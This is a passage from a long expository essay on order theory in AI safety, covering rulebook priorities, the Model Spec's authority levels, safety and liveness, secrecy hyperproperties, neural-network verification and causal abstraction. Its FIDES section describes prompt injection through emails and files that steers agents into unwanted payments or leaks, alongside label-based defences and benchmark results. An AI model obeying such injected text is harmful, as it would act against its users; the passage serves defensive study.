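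The main theorem here is that refining the agents' preferences can remove equilibria but never add one. Refinement keeps every strict preference, so an agent with no strictly better alternative under the refined preferences had none under the original ones.

Suppose two cars meet at a one-lane bridge, and each can go or wait. If the law only requires them to avoid collisions, there are three equilibria: either car goes while the other waits, or both wait. Suppose each manufacturer then adds progress as a goal ranked below the law. Both waiting is no longer an equilibrium, because either car would do better by going, but both going is still excluded. If the manufacturers had instead used weighted sums in which a delay counted for more than a collision, both going would have become an equilibrium.

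The theorem does not guarantee that any equilibrium remains. For example, if two cars can legally use either lane of a road, and the first does better in the same lane as the second while the second does better in a different lane, one of them can always gain by switching lanes.

Lercher and colleagues used the theorem to coordinate agents that keep their goals private, in a protocol called *belief play*:

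1. Each agent lists the equilibria of a game that combines its own true preferences with cautious assumptions about the others, such as that they care only about the law.
2. The agents exchange lists and keep the joint actions that appear on all of them.
3. They choose the one that scores highest on a public measure, with a fixed rule for ties.

The joint actions left after step 2 are exactly the true equilibria. Every true equilibrium is on every list, because the cautious assumptions are coarser than the true preferences. Conversely, any joint action on every list is a true equilibrium, because each agent has checked its own part against its true preferences.

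They applied this to ships, whose collision rules cover only two vessels at a time. A ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and, at the same time, turn to give way to another crossing its path. In seven encounters with two to four ships, every rule violation in the chosen equilibria was either unavoidable or forced by a conflicting rule of higher or incomparable priority. Behaviour counts as legal here if each ship breaks the rules as little as it can given what the others do. More behaviour is legal when the law leaves more priorities unspecified.

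### Planning over time and under uncertainty

*Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) covers players who care about the order in which events happen. A finite automaton tracks each player's progress, and a preorder ranks its states. One history is at least as good for a player as another if it ends in a state that ranks at least as high.

Partial orders make planning harder because a planner may have to keep considering many routes that no other route beats, whereas a total order would leave only the best. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) uses approximate search for such problems.

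Uncertainty creates another difficulty for strict priorities. If each rule scored a trajectory by its average violation, a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of a crash would outweigh any amount of driving in the wrong lane. The ranking of trajectories therefore depends heavily on how each rule measures risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend the formalism to uncertain outcomes.

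### Authority levels for language models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set out six levels, from highest to lowest:

1. root rules, which nobody can override;
2. system rules, which only OpenAI can set or change;
3. developers' instructions;
4. users' instructions;
5. guidelines, which context alone can override;
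6. material with no authority, such as quoted text and the output of tools.

OpenAI explained in 2026 that a request for a humorous "roast" generally overrides a lower-level policy against abuse, but a request for help making a bomb cannot override a higher rule.

The levels form a total order, but the instructions form only a total preorder because those at the same level tie. If two messages at the same level conflict, the later one wins. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. The rule about later messages cannot settle a conflict within a single message or between two sections of the Spec, so the model must rely on interpretation and the Spec's worked examples.

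OpenAI revised this chain of command in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still work within boundaries set by OpenAI, and users work within those set by developers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, but objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what to do in hard cases. Conflicts within a level are often hard cases.

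The Spec also differs from a rulebook in how it treats a rule or instruction that has been overridden. Under the 2025 version, a model should typically ignore an overridden instruction, whereas a rulebook still requires a car that must cross the line to cross it as little as possible.

### Acting when the order leaves options unranked

One objection to partial priorities is that an agent must act even when its options are unranked. A chatbot can often decline to act, but a car heading for a crate cannot, because carrying on is one of the options it has to compare. Choosing afresh at every moment carries the same risk as in the money pumps. Unless it follows a rule like Petersen's, a car that starts to swerve and then brakes hard could end up with 2 on lane keeping and 6 on comfort, which is worse than either manoeuvre alone.

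Censi and colleagues avoid the problem by having developers add priorities until the order is total, before the planner uses it. The car would drive the same way if its software had never contained a partial order, so the objection holds against using a partial order to make decisions.

But if we removed the partial order from the specification, we would lose the theorem that refinement preserves earlier verdicts. A regulator would then lose the assurance that every manufacturer's permitted additions respect the published priorities. The regulator could publish a total order instead, but manufacturers would then have no priorities left to choose.

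Without order theory, we would also lose an algorithm for posetal games called belief play. It uses the law's incomplete priorities in place of the agents' private preferences. It finds the right equilibria because refining the priorities never adds new ones. These proofs need only the definition of refinement, and the closure operator appears only in the method for amending priorities. We would lose nothing in describing the Model Spec's authority levels, because a numbered list expresses them completely.

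## Refining specifications: safety, liveness and information flow

Refinement is simpler for software specifications than for rulebooks, because software specifications only separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. An *execution* is an infinite sequence of states (if a program stops, its final state repeats forever), and a *property* is a set of executions. A program satisfies a property if the property contains every execution the program can produce.

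One property refines another if it is a subset of the other. Because inclusion is transitive, a program that refines a detailed design also meets any specification that the design refines, so it needs no separate check against that specification. Like the subsets of any set, properties form a lattice. The intersection of two properties contains the executions that satisfy both, and their union contains those that satisfy either.

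### Safety and liveness

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel without ever entering a closed room. If it enters the room, nothing it does later can undo the failure. If it never delivers the parcel, it also fails, but at no particular moment, because it could always still deliver later.

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider based two definitions on this difference. A property is a *safety* property if every violation happens at an identifiable point, after which no continuation is acceptable. It is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning has some acceptable continuation. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

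A closure operator C maps a property P to its safety part, C(P), which is the set of executions whose finite beginnings can all continue into executions in P. C(P) always contains P, and adding executions to P never removes any from C(P). Applying C again adds nothing, because any finite beginning that can continue into an execution in C(P) can also continue into one in P. The safety properties are the fixed points of C, and C(P) is the smallest safety property that contains P.

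For the liveness half, let L consist of P and everything outside C(P). The intersection of L and C(P) is then P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning can continue into P, that continuation is in L. Otherwise, all its continuations are outside C(P), so they are in L too.

For the robot, C(P) is "never enters the closed room", because any beginning that avoids the room could still be followed by a delivery. L is "delivers the parcel or enters the closed room". The simpler liveness property "delivers the parcel" would also work, since it has the same intersection with C(P).

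A runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot and can stop it, can enforce only the safety half. If it checks each move in advance, it can block the move through the door. But it can never establish that the robot has failed to deliver, and if it stops the robot in the corridor for good, the robot satisfies the safety half but violates the liveness half. A deadline such as "deliver within 100 steps" turns delivery into a safety property, because the monitor can detect at step 100 that the robot has failed. Stopping the robot at that point still will not get the parcel delivered.

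The safety and liveness halves also need different kinds of proof. To prove safety, we look for a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, such as "the robot is outside the room". To prove liveness, we look for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of steps left to the address.

The decomposition alone is less informative than it seems, because Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states. For example, "never enter the closed room" is the intersection of these two:

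- never enter the room, or end up parked at the depot forever;
- never enter the room, or end up parked at the address forever.

A monitor that checked these separately would never find a violation, because a robot that has been in the room can still go and park in either place. The closure operator recovers the requirement that a monitor can enforce, however the designer writes the specification. This result passes the removal test. Gumm showed in *Another Glance at the Alpern–Schneider Characterization of Safety and Liveness* that the theorem needs only a structure-preserving map between complete Boolean algebras, not the topology in which Alpern and Schneider proved it. Complete Boolean algebras are complete lattices that have complements and obey the distributive law.

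### Where refinement breaks secrecy

If a program satisfies a property, so does every refinement of it, because removing executions cannot introduce a bad one. Secrecy is different. Suppose a system holds a secret bit and an observer sees only its output:

- Specification: output 0 or 1.
- Program: output the secret bit.

The specification allows four executions, since either output can occur with either secret. In a system that can produce all four, an output of 1 does not rule out either value of the secret. The program produces only two of the four, so it refines the specification, yet its output reveals the secret.

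Secrecy here requires that, for every execution and every other value of the secret, some execution has that other value and the same output. We cannot tell from a single execution whether a system meets this requirement. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, therefore defined a *hyperproperty* as a set of properties, which specifies the acceptable sets of executions. They showed that hyperproperties can express security policies that properties cannot, and that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. Refinement is guaranteed to preserve a hyperproperty only if every subset of an acceptable set is also acceptable. Some hyperproperties fail this condition, so a secure system can have an insecure refinement (Kestrel Institute, *Hyperproperties Project*).

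One repair is to strengthen the requirement so that any two executions must give the same output. Removing executions cannot violate this requirement. The specification above does not meet it because it leaves the output open, so the designer would have to fix the output in advance. Kestrel Institute developed another repair, *pop-refinement*, which starts from the set of acceptable programs and shrinks it until one program remains. "Output the secret bit" is not in the initial set, so no later step can reach it. *Mapping Synthesis for Hyperproperties* automates the search for refinements that preserve secrecy, including requirements of the form "for every execution there is another", which are usually the hard ones.

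Some requirements for AI systems are also hyperproperties. For example, the requirement that a system behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching concerns a pair of executions, so the record of a single run cannot show a violation.

### Contracts between components

Engineers build large systems from components, and a component can rarely guarantee much if its surroundings may do anything. An *assume-guarantee contract* pairs an assumption A about the environment with a guarantee G that the component must meet whenever A holds. If we treat both as sets of behaviours, a contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when

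A ⊆ A′ and A ∩ G′ ⊆ G.

A new contract refines an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much wherever the old assumption holds. Suppose the robot's contract guarantees that it will stay out of the closed room if the door sensor responds within one second. A contract that allows the sensor two seconds refines this one. A contract that allows only half a second does not, even if it also guarantees that the robot will stay a metre from the door. An engineer can replace a component with one that meets a refined contract without rechecking the rest of the system. This rule depends on the refinement order running in opposite directions for assumptions and guarantees.

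*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives two conditions for connecting components into a larger system. The components' guarantees must together imply the larger system's guarantee. Those guarantees and the larger system's assumption must also together imply each component's assumption.

Two components can sometimes rely on each other's guarantees without circular reasoning. Suppose two robots start outside a shared aisle, and each guarantees to stay out at the next moment if the other is out now. By induction, both stay out forever. The argument works because each guarantee depends only on what has already happened. Capucci and Myers build this into their framework by making a component's output depend only on its current state. Liveness guarantees do not combine this way. If each robot guarantees to deliver its parcel eventually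 provided that the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

The framework covers ordinary state machines, systems with random transitions and systems governed by differential equations. It is a theory of how proofs combine, and Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work. They derive their rules from category theory, and the only order they need is logical implication.

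### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using formal verification to make AI systems safe. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* either proves that the system meets the specification in the model or bounds the probability that it does not. The paper uses "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider do, and the specification may even include hyperproperties.

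Refinement also describes how a world model should relate to reality. Where feasible, the model should *over-approximate* reality, meaning that it allows everything that could happen and perhaps more. For example, it can represent a person by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check them all. If nothing the model allows is harmful, then nothing that really happens will be harmful, because the real behaviours are a subset of those in the model. Bounds on a neural network's outputs rely on the same reasoning.

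However, this reasoning does not cover every hyperproperty. Suppose the world model allows either output whatever the secret is, but the real system always outputs the secret. A proof of secrecy would succeed in the model even though the real system leaks the secret. A verifier that combines over-approximation with secrecy requirements therefore needs a repair like those above.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model then does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. Some critics think the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every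 approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, but making the assumptions explicit does not ensure that ε is small.

Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could work in critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had stopped a planned machine-learning phase because it expected general AI models to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, announced revised aims in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that £18 million had moved to tools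 that let AI agents produce formally verified software and models.

By late 2026, the programme had produced theory, including Capucci and Myers's paper, and one team had built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA's *Funded projects* says the theory teams are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and proofs. In December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described the toolkit as still being built and tested. ARIA had also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. It had cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme had not yet produced a powerful AI system running under the guarantees proposed in 2024. Order theory provides the argument that what is proved about the model also holds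 in the world, but so far no measured result depends on it.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Language-model agents can already use a narrower kind of specification based on a lattice. These agents read emails, web pages and files, which may contain text designed to manipulate them (*prompt injection*). Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) proposed labelling each piece of data and giving any combination of pieces the join of their labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues used this idea to build an agent called FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

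In the simplest version, each label marks data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. Untrusted ranks above trusted and secret above public, so a higher label means more restrictions. If an agent combines an untrusted public web page with a trusted secret memo, the result is untrusted and secret. A more detailed version lists the people who may read each document. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one report and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

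Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary software checks the labels against two main policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if all the data that led to the decision is trusted, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. These checks do not depend on whether the language model recognises an attack.

Because joins never lower a label, a single untrusted email makes the agent's whole context untrusted, which blocks many later actions. FIDES avoids this by keeping such data out of the context. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The main model sees only the names of the variables that hold the emails. A separate model with no access to tools reads the emails and stores a summary in another variable, which the main model sends without reading. A malicious email could distort the summary, but it could not change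 the recipient or trigger other actions.

Sometimes the main model needs information about the content, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Costa and colleagues therefore add a lattice that ranks data types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers at the bottom and free text at the top. A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an action while excluding untrusted text.

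FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which means that for any given sequence of steps by the agent, changing the secret data does not change what the agent writes to public channels. This property compares two executions, but a monitor can guarantee it by using labels to enforce a stricter safety property, that the agent never sends data labeled secret to a public channel.

The guarantee does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of steps. If the agent books a public meeting room only when a secret file mentions a merger, the booking reveals that the file mentions one. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent reads secret data. The guarantee also does not cover what an observer can infer from timing, and its proof assumes that the language model is deterministic.

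Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated environments, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The last column is the simple average of the other four.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
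| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent, compared with 152 against the basic agent without checks. AgentDojo counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real breach. The checks also halved the number of tasks the basic agent completed, and FIDES recovered some of that loss. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

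Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the loss in completed tasks is probably smaller now. But a better model still cannot complete tasks that the policies forbid. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but the policies block the payment once the agent has read the file.

The perfect security score also needs qualification, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The test therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but in practice someone must label the data without knowing where an attack will appear.

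Later work applies labels to more of what agents do. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks the files and network data that an agent's shell commands use, keeps the labels on files between sessions and refers violations to the agent's approval process. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews methods for enforcing restrictions when data passes between agents, and for finishing a task after a restriction blocks one way of doing it.

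Costa and colleagues note that they need only joins, so half of the lattice structure is unused. The join is the lowest label that keeps the restrictions on both inputs, so it adds no unnecessary ones. It passes the removal test because without some form of join, FIDES would have no rule for labelling combined data and would lose its measured security.

### From intent to the first specification

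Refinement relates one formal specification to another. Nobody has written down what people want as a set of executions, so no refinement step can lead from human intent to the first specification. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann accepts that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against". The letter also describes a team that used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that specification without compressing anything.

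The objection is correct, and it matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years. On a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, AI models produced verified code for 27 to 82 per cent of tasks, depending on the proof language. If AI can supply the proofs, most of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people write and audit specifications, for example by finding edge cases and counterexamples.

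People can use counterexamples to fix a specification that is too loose. For example, the robot's specification might allow it to throw the parcel over a fence. A person who sees that execution can add a requirement that rules it out. This refines the specification, so every property already proved for it still holds. But the specification may still allow other unwanted executions that nobody has found.

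Refinement cannot fix a specification that is too strict, because it only removes executions. If a specification bars a robot from a closed room, but that room is its only way out of a fire, its owner may want it to go through. Allowing this requires a looser specification, and proofs that relied on the old one may then fail. Secrecy requirements are even harder to audit with examples, because a person cannot judge them from one execution.

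Verification can reduce how much people have to judge for themselves. A policy about who may read an email is much shorter than the software that follows it, so the policy is easier to check. But the most ambitious specification that Dalrymple and colleagues consider would encode everything humans might want in every context, and checking that against human intent could be as hard as checking the AI system directly.

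## Replacing a neural network with a simpler model

A specification is useful only if someone can check the system against it. Neural networks are hard to check because they usually have too many possible inputs to test one by one, and their weights do not show how they reach an answer. Researchers address both problems by substituting something simpler. Verification tools replace exact sets of possible values with simpler sets that contain them. Interpretability researchers look for a short algorithm that behaves as the network does, even when they alter its internal computations.

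### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced *abstract interpretation* in 1977 as a way to analyse a program without running it on every input. The analysis follows a whole set of possible values through the program at once. Exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the analysis uses simpler shapes, such as intervals. A map α takes each set to the smallest shape that contains it, and a map γ takes each shape to the set of values it covers. For intervals, α takes {0, 1, 3} to [0, 3], and γ takes [0, 3] to all the numbers from 0 to 3, which include values that were not in the original set, such as 2. The two maps form a Galois connection.

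A step of the analysis is *sound* if the shape it produces covers every value that the real step could produce from the values covered by the previous shape. A chain of sound steps is also sound. As with a world model that over-approximates reality, a final shape with no forbidden values proves that the program can't produce any. If the shape does contain a forbidden value, the analysis is inconclusive, because the shape may cover values that the program can't produce.

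Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is a − b, and the specification says it must never exceed 1.5. Interval analysis goes as follows:

1. x + 1 is in [1, 2], and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so a is in [1, 2].
2. By the same reasoning, b is in [0, 1].
3. The smallest possible a − b is 1 − 1 = 0 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2, so the output is in [0, 2].

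The analysis fails to prove the specification, although the output is (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second. Intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same x. For the same reason, the interval for x − x is [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0. If the output were a + b, the interval would be [1, 3], which is exact because both neurons increase with x.

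We can fix this by splitting the input. The output is in [0.5, 1.5] both when x is in [0, 0.5] and when x is in [0.5, 1], which proves the specification. We can also keep track of the shared input by writing x as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown between −1 and 1. Then a is 1.5 + 0.5e and b is 0.5 + 0.5e, so subtracting b from a cancels e and leaves exactly 1. A shape written this way, with each quantity equal to a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, is called a *zonotope*. In 2018, Timon Gehr and colleagues presented AI2, a tool that pushed zonotopes and other shapes through image classifiers, and much of today's work on verifying neural networks builds on it.

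### Shapes with no best choice

Unlike intervals, zonotopes do not always provide a single smallest region that covers a given set of values. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. Its graph is flat up to 0 and then rises to 1. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre and the graph is not, so any zonotope that covers the graph must include extra points. One such zonotope bounds the output between 0 and 1 for every x, and another bounds it between x/2 and x/2 + ½. Neither contains the other, and no zonotope that covers the graph fits inside both.

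Neither option contains the other, and no zonotope that covers the graph fits inside both. At x = −1, such a zonotope could include only the output 0, because that is the only output both options allow. At x = 1, it would have to include the output 1. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so its centre would be at (0, ½), and it would have to include (0, 1), the point opposite (0, 0). But at x = 0 the second option allows outputs only up to ½. There is therefore no smallest zonotope that covers the graph, and α does not exist.

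Polyhedra, which are shapes with flat sides, have a similar problem with curved sets. No polyhedron is the tightest fit around a disc, because we can always cut off another corner. This matters for networks that use curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, instead of ReLU.

Tools based on these shapes therefore have only γ, not a full Galois connection. That is enough for soundness, because its definition does not use α. But the tool's designer must choose among several sound shapes, and a poor choice can make a true specification impossible to prove.

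### What verifiers can prove

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives each tool a network, a set of inputs and a requirement. A typical requirement is that a classifier gives the same answer for every small change to a particular image. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that tools earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong verdict, and scored nothing if they ran out of time. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and seven tools finished.

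The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions, uses optimisation to tighten them, and splits the problem into cases if the bounds are still too loose. NeuralSAT, which combines similar bounds with techniques from logic solvers, came second, and PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, came third. Given enough time, PyRAT always produces an answer for a ReLU network, but the competition allowed at most six hours for all the problems in a benchmark.

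The networks varied greatly in size. Those in the ACAS Xu benchmark, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 hidden neurons each, while the image classifier VGG-16 has about 138 million weights. A large network can still be manageable if the set of inputs is small. One entrant, NNV, also includes a statistical method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Leading language models are far larger than any of these networks.

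Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved in 2021 that, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot verify. They had already shown that any continuous function can be closely approximated by a network on which intervals give almost exact bounds. A designer can therefore build a network that lets interval analysis verify a given specification, but not every true one.

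### Learning to deduce on a lattice

In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) used abstract interpretation to train a network rather than to check one. Their main test was Sudoku. The exact state of knowledge about a puzzle is the set of completed grids that are still possible, which is usually too large to store. They replaced it with a list of the digits still possible in each cell. These lists form a lattice, in which the meet of two states keeps, for each cell, the digits that appear in both.

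Like intervals, the lists lose connections between values. If two cells must contain 1 and 2 in some order, both lists are {1, 2}, which also allows two 1s or two 2s. Unlike zonotopes, the lists have a best abstraction, because α can collect, for each cell, every digit that appears there in at least one of the possible grids.

A deduction is sound if it removes only values that no remaining solution uses. A solver repeats such deductions until it reaches a fixed point. For example, suppose three whole numbers from 0 to 100 satisfy x < y, y < z and z < 3. The solver finds that z is 2 on its first pass through the conditions, that y is 1 on its second and that x is 0 on its third. A fourth pass changes nothing, so the solver has reached a fixed point.

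The Lattice Deduction Transformer learns its deductions from solved puzzles:

1. The network reads the lists and gives each remaining digit a confidence.
2. The program removes digits whose confidence is below about 10 per cent.
3. If the puzzle is neither solved nor contradictory, the program picks an undecided cell at random and fills in its likeliest digit.
4. The program returns to step 1. After a contradiction, it starts again from the original puzzle.

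A network with 800,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 puzzles and rearranged copies of them, solved 99.988 per cent of 422,786 hard test puzzles within 1,000 rounds of search. Over three training runs, it gave 4 wrong answers in about 1.27 million attempts and left the other puzzles it failed to solve unanswered. Two earlier small networks, which pass hidden vectors instead of lists between steps, solved 55.4 and 79.5 per cent and got the rest wrong.

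This soundness was measured, not guaranteed, because the network can remove a correct digit. Soundness also weakened on unfamiliar puzzles. In a hexagonal variant of Sudoku, models trained on puzzles with 24 to 36 cells solved 77.2 per cent of puzzles with 42 to 60 cells and answered 15.8 per cent wrongly.

The α map matters most for problems with many solutions. A large maze can have millions of shortest routes, and training on only one penalises the network for choosing another. Davis and colleagues instead sampled up to 512 routes and used α to combine those consistent with the network's choices so far. This raised accuracy from 99.0 to 99.8 per cent, although they used the test mazes to pick the best version of each model.

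How much the lattice itself contributes is less clear. In one experiment, the network carried extra memory between steps in addition to the lists. Accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent to 71.6 per cent when this memory was the network's hidden state, and to 43.3 per cent when it was a separate scratchpad. Every version kept the lattice, so the result shows only that these kinds of extra memory reduced accuracy, and it does not isolate the lattice's effect.

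A better test is to train the same network to fill in the whole grid at once, without the lattice or the search. With 1,000 hexagonal training puzzles, this version solved 88.9 per cent of test puzzles of familiar sizes, compared with 100 per cent for the full method. With all 3,957 training puzzles, it solved 99.3 per cent. On puzzles of these sizes, the lattice and search mainly reduced the amount of training data needed.

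### Matching a network to an algorithm

Verification can show what a network will never do, but not how it works. Researchers use *causal abstraction* to test whether a short algorithm describes the network's internal steps. They treat the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which some variables determine others. An *intervention* overrides part of a model, for example by fixing a variable at 1.

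Paul Rubenstein and colleagues set out the basic requirement in 2017. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The pair is an *exact transformation* if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L_i is the network after the intervention and Run gives the state that results. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the algorithm.

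They also required ω, which maps interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, to be monotone, meaning that it preserves their order. One intervention ranks at least as high as another if it fixes everything the other fixes, at the same values. If fixing one neuron corresponds to fixing the algorithm's variable B, then fixing a second neuron as well must correspond to an intervention that still fixes B at the same value. Without this condition, the larger intervention on the network could correspond to the smaller one on the algorithm.

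*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) adapted the theory to neural networks, where one concept is often spread over many neurons that also encode other concepts. It allows interventions that change how a variable is computed, as well as ones that fix its value. It also describes many interpretability methods within this framework, including *steering*, which changes a model's activations to alter its behaviour.

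*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that an exact transformation does not specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A *constructive abstraction* adds this information by assigning a separate group of neurons to each variable and ignoring any neurons left over.

### Swapping values between two runs

Researchers test such a match with *interchange interventions*, which give part of a model the value it would have had on a different input. The following example is adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). The input is two pairs of symbols, where each symbol is 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second does (B₂), then checks whether B₁ equals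 B₂.

In the network, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Their sum, p, is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair, and their sum is q. Later layers compute ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), and a positive result means "no". The hypothesis is that the first two neurons play the role of B₁.

1. Choose a base input, (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes".
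2. Choose a source input, (1, 0) and (0, 0), whose first pair does not match.
3. Run the algorithm on the source and note that B₁ is false. Run it on the base with B₁ set to false. B₂ is still true, so the answer becomes "no".
4. Run the network on the source and record the values of the first two neurons, 1 and 0. Run it on the base, overwrite those neurons with the recorded values and let the later layers finish. Now p is 1 and q is 0, so the result is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which also means "no".

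*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If the researcher had picked neurons that did not encode B₁, the swap would usually have had the wrong effect.

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and others could not find such groups in a network trained on this kind of task, but they did find the variables after rotating the activations of a layer. *Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically, by adjusting it until swaps in the rotated space have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

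### When every algorithm matches

A rotation is one kind of *alignment map*, an invertible function applied to a layer before the swap. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five conditions:

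- the possible inputs are countable;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- every layer has states that lead to each possible output;
- the order in which the algorithm computes its variables fits the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third conditions make this possible. A layer's state identifies the input, so an arbitrary map can encode what the algorithm would do on that input. The map can then send the layer to a state that produces the required answer, because every output is reachable from that layer. The map itself can therefore perform the algorithm's computation, even if the network computes its answer differently.

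The experiments also matched algorithms to networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model must complete a sentence such as "Ana and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to" with "Ana". The algorithm first works out which name is repeated. With a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random, untrained weights. They reached more than 80 per cent on a small untrained network for comparing pairs. Linear maps did much worse on the untrained language model and came close to a perfect match only after full training.

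A high score with a powerful map is therefore no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. However, accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on sentences with names not used in training. The maps had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the repeated name.

Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on this distinction. They accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements every such algorithm, because the map lets an experimenter control the network in the way the algorithm specifies. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training. If a child compares shapes and faces by the algorithm above, we can predict that the child will also be able to compare arrows. We can't make such a prediction from a map contrived for a fixed list of inputs.

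This reply makes causal abstraction harder to satisfy trivially, but the case for an abstraction then depends mostly on meeting a standard that is not in the formal definition. The reply also doesn't specify which maps to allow. Many researchers use only linear maps, because later layers can easily read information stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is independent reason to think that a network stores the relevant information linearly, which some networks do not.

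### When a linear map misleads

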